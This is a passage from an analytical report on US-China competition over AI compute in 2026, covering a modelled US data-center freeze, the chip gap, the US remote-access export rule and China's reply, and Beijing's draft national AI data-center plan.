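Some of the evidence suggests a milder conclusion, that investors feared only a slowdown in construction. On 5 November the chipmakers fell much further than Microsoft, which lost 3.6 percent after gaining the day before. Investors who feared that customers would stop paying for AI should have sold the cloud companies heavily too. Slower construction hurts firms that sell equipment but may help firms that already own data centers. Shen mentions this explanation but thinks it assumes too much rationality. Silicon Valley 101 takes it more seriously and notes that companies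 with compute could charge more if demand held up.

Oracle's November financing is also evidence against an immediate spiral, since a company at the center of Stargate could still raise $20 billion while the market was falling. But half of that money was debt, so Oracle became more exposed to the kind of delay Shen describes.

### What a nationwide freeze would do

GeekPark tried to put numbers on the most extreme outcome. Its article of 10 November asks what would happen to AI if the United States stopped starting new data centers altogether. It makes three assumptions:

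1. Every planned project that has not begun construction stops, in all states.
2. Every project already under construction opens on time.
3. Chips remain available, so power and land are the only limits.

It also leaves out any data centers that American companies might build abroad.

Existing American data centers use about 60 gigawatts, and estimates of the capacity under construction range from 57 to 90 gigawatts. Under the freeze, total capacity would stop growing around 2028 at about 120–150 gigawatts, or 2 to 2.5 times today's level. The freeze would block another 230–340 gigawatts of planned capacity.

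The article then estimates the effect on "effective compute," meaning physical computing multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If chips do five times as many calculations and new methods need only a third as many for the same result, effective compute grows fifteenfold. The table shows the yearly growth GeekPark assumes for training the most advanced models.

| Yearly growth | Recent trend | After the freeze takes effect |
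|---|---|---|
| Power used for training | 2.2–2.9 times | None |
| Computing per watt | About 2 times | About 2 times |
| Physical compute | 4–5 times | About 2 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3 times | About 3 times |
| Effective compute | 12–15 times | About 6 times |

GeekPark concludes that AI would slow down markedly but wouldn't stop. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the estimate for algorithms. With a more optimistic estimate of tenfold algorithmic improvement a year, growth falls from 40–50 times to about 20, again a cut of half or a little more.

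Halving the growth rate of effective compute less than doubles the time AI takes to reach a given level. A thousandfold increase takes about 2.6 to 2.8 years at 12 to 15 times a year and 3.9 years at six times a year, so the delay is a little over a year. But the shortfall in effective compute keeps growing, and after two years of frozen power, American developers would have between a sixth and a quarter of what they would otherwise have had.

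The calculation's main weakness is that the freeze limits the country's total capacity, while the growth figures describe only the power used to train the most advanced models. The largest training runs now use a little over 100 megawatts, a tiny share of 120 gigawatts. Companies could keep giving their largest runs more power for years by taking it from other work. GeekPark recognizes this conflict between training and other work, noting that running models for users will take about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. Users might therefore notice the freeze before researchers do, through higher prices or limits on use.

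GeekPark's partial answer is that a training run works best on one enormous site. On current trends, the largest run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and a freeze would stop many sites of that size before construction began. Developers could split a run between several smaller data centers, as Google has done, but slow connections between them waste some of the compute.

GeekPark also says that much of the planned capacity was never likely to be built. Companies have asked the Texas grid operator to connect about 474 gigawatts of large projects, around five times the grid's peak load, and most of these requests are speculative. The scenario is also mild in one respect, because American capacity at least doubles by about 2028 under the freeze, while the research firm Synergy had forecast that it would double by 2029 without one.

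The specialists in the Silicon Valley 101 discussion expected something much less drastic. Ethan Xu thought that substantial delays over the next one or two years were almost certain and that residents would stop some projects entirely. Any new Texas law would probably take effect only in September 2027. But Ethan Xu didn't believe that such a business-friendly state would adopt an extreme ban, and estimated that new obligations would add 10 to 20 percent to costs in a bad case. Christina Xu considered the backlash mostly election-season emotion. She may have underestimated it, since Bruce Liu, the third specialist, warned against doing so, and Abbott had stopped permits before anyone voted.

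GeekPark sees an opportunity for Chinese companies. The best open models were on average about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, and closed models would be easier to catch if they improved more slowly. Chinese labs also have long experience with efficient models. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, rose from about 1 percent in late 2024 to between 50 and 60 percent in 2026 by several counts. OpenRouter doesn't include ChatGPT's own traffic, so these figures are weak evidence about the whole market.

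### The compute gap

Other Chinese writers thought their compatriots were too confident. In June, Xie Zefeng (2026) wrote in *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* that China's shortage of advanced chips would keep it behind for a long time. Xie also suspected that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk were praising Chinese AI to make China complacent, a tactic known in Chinese as 捧杀, or ruining someone with flattery.

Xie's central claim is that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each have more compute than all Chinese AI companies combined. The article cites no source for this, but its other figures make it plausible for at least Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google, by its account, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. According to the article, the United States also controls over 70 percent of advanced AI processors and China has an eighth as many, which would give China about 9 percent. The four American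 companies planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77 percent from 2025.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, estimated a much smaller gap. It put American computing capacity in early 2025 at 2,400 exaflops and China's at 1,053, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) The institute probably counted many kinds of computers, whereas the eightfold gap covers only advanced AI chips, which are the better measure for training large models. Counts of data centers are much less useful. Xie cites 5,427 in the United States, but Zhang and Wen cite a national laboratory's count of 2,810.

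Xie thinks the gap matters most for training. Chinese processors can run finished models reasonably well but are little used for training the largest ones, and their software is less mature than Nvidia's. Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of the Chinese AI company iFlytek, said that domestic compute was going through a painful period and had limited the training of models that handle very long texts. Both have reasons to stress the problem. Xie wants investors and the media to be patient with Chinese chipmakers, and iFlytek would benefit from better chips.

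Xie wrote before Texas stopped issuing permits and before the market fell. But neither event took chips away from American companies, and American capacity would still at least double under the freeze GeekPark described. If the number of chips grew at the same rate as the power supply, China would need 16 to 20 times its present stock of advanced chips to match the United States around 2028. Even by the institute's smaller ratio, it would need about five times its present capacity.

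Slower progress in American AI might also help Chinese labs less than GeekPark hopes. According to Xie, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers hold down their costs through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American models improved more slowly, these developers would have less to learn from. Jiang wrote that electricity was becoming the main limit in the United States, while Xie complains that China lacks chips, a shortage it can't make up for by building data centers in a year.

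## What Beijing protested and what it built in 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent time on them in another country. Zhang and Tang, two Shanghai researchers, had recommended this workaround in 2023. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop it, and the next day China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Foreign Ministry both objected.

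Chinese planners had spent part of the same year drafting a national network of AI data centers. The building program is probably better evidence of Beijing's priorities than its protests, which cost almost nothing compared with the billions of yuan needed for a data center.

### The American rule on remote access

*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the renting as a loophole in the controls on physical sales. One suspected seller was Megaspeed International, a data-center company in Singapore. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because Washington thinks companies there may pass the chips on to China. Qualifying customers with an American parent company are exempt, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced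 IC Design* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

A broader restriction covers data centers anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that are based in China or Chinese-owned. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed (in trillions of operations per second) by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The 3,000 H800 chips that Chinese investors thought DeepSeek might have in early 2025 would total about four times the threshold. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large Chinese customer's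 computing among them.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule also loosens some controls by repealing most of the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI chip exports.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, uses the term "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" for the processors that earlier rules called advanced computing chips. The bureau says it wants to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions, and it doesn't mention any plan to build AI vastly better than humans. The Energy Department had already used "Super Intelligence" in a similarly loose way for the Genesis Mission.

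### Two replies on 17 November

MOFCOM accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It also said the rule departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way."

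Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun called the American practices "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" at the Foreign Ministry's briefing. The ministry had also called the CHIPS Act's guardrails "economic coercion" in 2022. "Long-arm jurisdiction" is a Chinese complaint about American law reaching into other countries. It describes this rule fairly well, since the rule limits which customers a Malaysian data center can serve with American chips. Guo promised "necessary steps" to protect China's interests.

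Neither published reply mentioned superintelligence, although Xinhua reported that Guo was asked about a rule on "American super intelligence technology." MOFCOM also omitted the word from its question. In the Chinese text, which National Business Daily (2026) published in full, the questioner asks only about "advanced semiconductors" (先进半导体).

The omission is weak evidence about what officials fear. Both ministries were arguing that Washington treats ordinary commerce as a security matter, and agreeing that the chips led to superintelligence would have undermined that argument. Even an official who privately believed in an American breakout would have had reason to avoid the word.

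MOFCOM's language was tougher than in June, when Washington closed some other gaps in its chip controls. At the time, spokesperson He Yongqian said that China had "always opposed" such abuse of export controls and told Washington to correct its wrong practices, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). The reported remarks contain no threat of countermeasures.

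Even the November threat was conditional, and neither ministry named a measure or a deadline. Trump left that day for a trip to Asia that included the APEC summit in Shenzhen, so Beijing had a reason to leave room for a deal. The comment period and the 90 days for existing data centers also gave both governments time to bargain.

### Do officials protest only when Washington denies China something?

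The replies fit the hypothesis that Chinese officials protest when the United States denies China chips or computing power, and say little when it adds capacity of its own. The table compares this hypothesis with American measures since January 2025.

| American measure | Main effect | Official Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies affecting mature-node chips, January 2025 | More American production and, allegedly, cheap exports | MOFCOM calls Chinese firms' concerns reasonable |
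| Stargate, January 2025 | More American compute | None in the briefings examined through 7 February |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | More American compute, along with tighter export controls | Two mild sentences from the Foreign Ministry |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | More American research capacity | None in three Foreign Ministry transcripts that week |
| Closing of chip "loopholes," June 2026 | Less access for China | MOFCOM demands a correction |
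| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Less access for China | Both ministries object, and MOFCOM threatens countermeasures |

The protests are well documented, but the evidence of silence about American data centers comes from only a few briefings over two years in which the ministries spoke to reporters almost every working week. A single strong statement about those data centers on another day would weaken the hypothesis considerably.

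The first row is a partial counterexample, because the subsidies did not deny China anything. Chinese chipmakers' reports that they were losing sales mattered instead.

A better hypothesis is therefore that officials protest when an American measure directly hurts Chinese companies. That would also explain two other complaints that Global Times reported in 2026 about measures that did not cut off China's supply of chips: American tariffs on drones in August and a ban on DeepSeek in American government agencies in October.

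But commercial harm doesn't explain every protest. The Foreign Ministry criticized the Golden Dome missile shield in 2025, though the shield takes no business from anyone in China. The ministry's apparent silence about Stargate suggests that it hadn't put data centers in the same category as weapons, at least in public. A ministry statement that American compute threatened strategic stability would be an important change.

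### The draft plan for a national network

Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that China was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, was leading the work. The planners wanted to link the country's scattered computing facilities into one network by 2028, with China Mobile and China Telecom operating most of it. The amounts and dates could change before the government adopts a final plan.

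Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including the AI chips. This requirement has a security purpose, because Washington has repeatedly changed which chips China may buy. It also guarantees Chinese chipmakers an enormous customer. In 2022 China told the WTO that part of the CHIPS Act's funding was illegal because it amounted to a domestic-content requirement. If the Chinese government pays for data centers on condition that they use Chinese chips, Washington could make the same complaint with more justification.

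The local-content target may conflict with the deadline. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warns that limited Chinese chip production could delay the 2028 schedule. A government that expected the United States to gain an unbeatable lead within two or three years would probably want every foreign chip it could get. The planners would instead reserve four-fifths of the core technology for domestic suppliers, accepting some delay in return for independence. They might still do that if they expected such a lead and thought foreign supplies were about to stop, but the requirement fits a long competition better than a short one.

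The plan is also small next to American spending. It averages $59 billion a year, about a twelfth of the more than $700 billion that American technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (Virata, 2026). The energy specialist Ethan Xu estimated that an American AI data center costs $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the whole Chinese program would pay for about six gigawatts, less than the 10-gigawatt campus OpenAI leased in August. The plan understates total Chinese investment because Alibaba and other private companies are building too, but it is too small to be a serious attempt to match American spending.

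### Why CNN's figure was almost twice as large

China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026) summarizes an October CNN report of a Chinese plan worth $560 billion to expand "information infrastructure." That figure very likely comes from a five-year plan for the information and communications industry that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced in September, not from a near doubling of the June plan. The ministry expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment by 2030, according to Science and Technology Daily's *《信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划》印发* (2026). That is $561 billion at the exchange rate in the June reports, about 6.77 yuan to the dollar.

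An even larger figure circulated in July. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) cites a cost estimate from the broker China Securities for a program that combines several kinds of infrastructure.

| Amount | In US dollars at June's rate | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan | $295 billion | AI data centers and the links between them | Draft, reported from unnamed sources |
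| 3.8 trillion yuan | $561 billion | Telecom networks, data centers and satellite networks | Target in an official plan |
| 26 trillion yuan | $3.8 trillion | Electricity, water, telecoms, compute, logistics and underground pipes | A broker's estimate for an official program |

The three amounts overlap, so adding them would probably count some data centers two or three times. Only the first is specifically for AI data centers, and it is the least official.

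It is also unclear who would pay. The Decoder reported that the money for the June plan would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, while The Straits Times reported that computing networks in the wider program should rely mainly on corporate investment. Both could be true, since China Mobile and China Telecom are state-controlled companies. The source of the money matters because a company that has to earn back its investment will focus more on customers than a ministry that wants capacity for strategic reasons would.

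The industry ministry's plan sets a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030. A government research institute counted 1,053 exaflops in China in early 2025, so the target implies growth of about 45 percent a year. The institute probably counted some computers that aren't meant for AI, in which case AI capacity would have to grow faster. Even so, the target doesn't look like a sudden mobilization, because China's AI capacity grew by 74.1 percent in 2024.

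The cost of one new site suggests that the target and the draft plan are roughly the same size. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that a 5 billion yuan data center in Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, should eventually provide 30 exaflops. At that cost per exaflop, 9,800 exaflops would cost about 1.6 trillion yuan. This is only a rough check, since it relies on local officials' figures for one project and ignores the capacity China already has.

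### The reasons in official and party texts

The official texts give several reasons for building, and American data centers are not prominent among them. An official at the industry ministry explained the September plan by citing fiercer competition among great powers over emerging technologies, the opportunities AI offers, and weaknesses in China's infrastructure and core technology. The competition among great powers clearly includes the United States, but this reason doesn't refer to American compute in particular.

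The premier's annual Government Work Report, which has more authority than a ministry official's explanation, promised projects in 2026 for very large AI computing clusters and for coordinating computing with electricity supply, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *从空间布局到错峰运行* (2026). The newspaper itself gave a practical explanation, that people are using AI models more and the models need expensive power. Virata likewise attributes domestic aims to the June plan, including wider use of AI across the economy and progress in quantum computing and humanoid robots, but also writes that Beijing wants a stronger position in the AI race against the United States.

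Party and state media talk about competition more freely. On 9 June *Banyuetan*, a magazine that Xinhua publishes for the party's propaganda department, ran *算力竞争* (2026). The article's full title calls the contest for compute another struggle over "energy," and its introduction describes compute as a new focus of global competition. In October Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) called the city of Ulanqab a new frontier in the "global race for computing power." In November Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026) asked whether China or the United States had the better energy strategy.

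The Foreign Ministry had avoided such language in June, but state journalists write partly to make data centers in Inner Mongolia sound important. Neither the ministry's wording nor the journalists' shows how planners chose a budget.

The clearest link between Chinese construction and American policy is the export controls. In March, Zheng (2026) wrote in the state newspaper China Daily that Beijing was turning its advantage in electricity into a "strategic counterweight" to American limits on advanced chips (*Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race*). The reasoning is that cheap power makes less efficient chips tolerable. If a Chinese processor needs twice as much electricity for the same calculation but electricity costs half as much, the power bill is the same. The buyer still has to pay for more chips, though, and Chinese factories have to produce them.

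The Straits Times puts more emphasis on rivalry, saying that competition with the United States over AI has made infrastructure a strategic priority for Beijing. But it also lists reasons that would exist without American data centers. Laying pipes would create construction jobs during a property slump, and better logistics would connect large cities with remote suppliers. Its list covers water and transport as well as compute, so it is a poor guide to the motives for the AI part alone.

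### Empty racks and local ambitions

Chinese writers who worried about an American bubble had similar problems at home. On 10 June, the day after its article on global competition, *Banyuetan* published *算力供给* (2026), whose title refers to computing power being both scarce and idle. The magazine blamed a structural mismatch of resources. For example, a region might have thousands of idle ordinary servers while AI companies wait for advanced processors, or its capacity might be too far from customers who need fast responses.

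The industry ministry's plan could make this worse, because it calls for building infrastructure "moderately ahead" (适度超前) of demand. In 2025, Joe Tsai of Alibaba criticized investors for building ahead of demand. A state can wait longer than a private developer for a return, but unused data centers are wasteful in both countries.

Local governments are competing to build anyway. Chen reports that Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, plans to invest 100 billion yuan in a data and computing park on a barren island by 2030, equal to one-twentieth of the entire draft national plan. Some experts Chen mentions fear that competition among towns and counties will produce more infrastructure than is needed.

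Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, shows the scale of the building and the possible waste. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang Yiyi, 2026) reports that an industrial zone there has signed 109 computing projects worth more than 700 billion yuan. Builders have finished 720,000 server racks, of which 460,000 are in operation. The other 36 percent may be waiting for chips, customers or a power connection, so they don't prove that the city has overbuilt. There is also demand, since the first phase of one large campus is fully booked. Xinhua reports that computing capacity across Inner Mongolia nearly quadrupled in under two years to 363 exaflops.

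*全球算力选址竞赛* (2026), by an industry commentator who writes as Sikai, argues that places like Ulanqab supply land, water and power for data centers while the national government gains strategic capacity and technology companies take the profits. It says taxes and skilled jobs go to headquarters in the big cities, leaving the host region with low-end maintenance work and long-term debts for energy projects. Sikai makes a similar criticism of Texas, the Gulf states and the Nordic countries, so the complaint is more about data centers in general than about Chinese planning.

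Sikai also draws the most direct link to American policy. Sikai writes that companies chose sites for cheap power and land until about 2024, but that rivalry between China and the United States, an AI arms race and sanctions then turned compute into a strategic asset like an oil field. But Sikai is an industry writer with no evident access to planners, and some of the same sites still attract companies mainly because their electricity is cheap.

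### How to recognize a security dilemma

Companies and hospitals in both China and the United States want to use AI, so both countries could be building data centers without reacting to each other. Evidence of a security dilemma would have to show that planners in one country changed their plans because of what the other had built.

The best evidence that Beijing was building out of fear of falling behind would be an internal Chinese document that set a compute target by reference to American capacity or warned of that capacity's military use. Fear would also be a likely explanation if Beijing raised its targets soon after an American expansion without new evidence of Chinese demand, kept expensive training clusters in reserve for the military, or scattered them across protected sites despite serious disadvantages for ordinary users.

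Under ordinary development policy, by contrast, planners would follow the normal five-year cycle, choose sites with cheap electricity, and cut back where racks stood empty. They would care at least as much about factories using AI as about training the most powerful model, and they would keep building even if the Americans stopped.

Most of what is known about the 2026 plans fits development policy. The industry ministry's plan and the Six Networks belong to the regular planning period that ends in 2030, and their stated aims are largely economic. The government has been moving computing to regions with spare energy since before Stargate. Local officials in Shatian are more likely thinking about investment in their town than about OpenAI.

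The chip requirement is the main exception. Washington restricted chips, citing national security, Chinese planners then turned to domestic suppliers, and each improvement in Chinese AI gives American officials another reason to tighten the controls. The November rule extends this cycle to rented compute and gives Chinese companies another reason to want data centers at home. This resembles a security dilemma, but American restrictions drive it more than American data-center construction does. The requirement could also be partly meant to protect Huawei's business.

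The American slowdown offers a test of how much the American buildup influences Beijing's targets. If new American projects remain stalled in 2027 and Beijing keeps to its targets, domestic aims are probably enough to explain the targets. If Beijing relaxes them because the pressure has eased, or raises them when American construction recovers, the American buildup mattered more to Chinese planners than their published reasons suggest.
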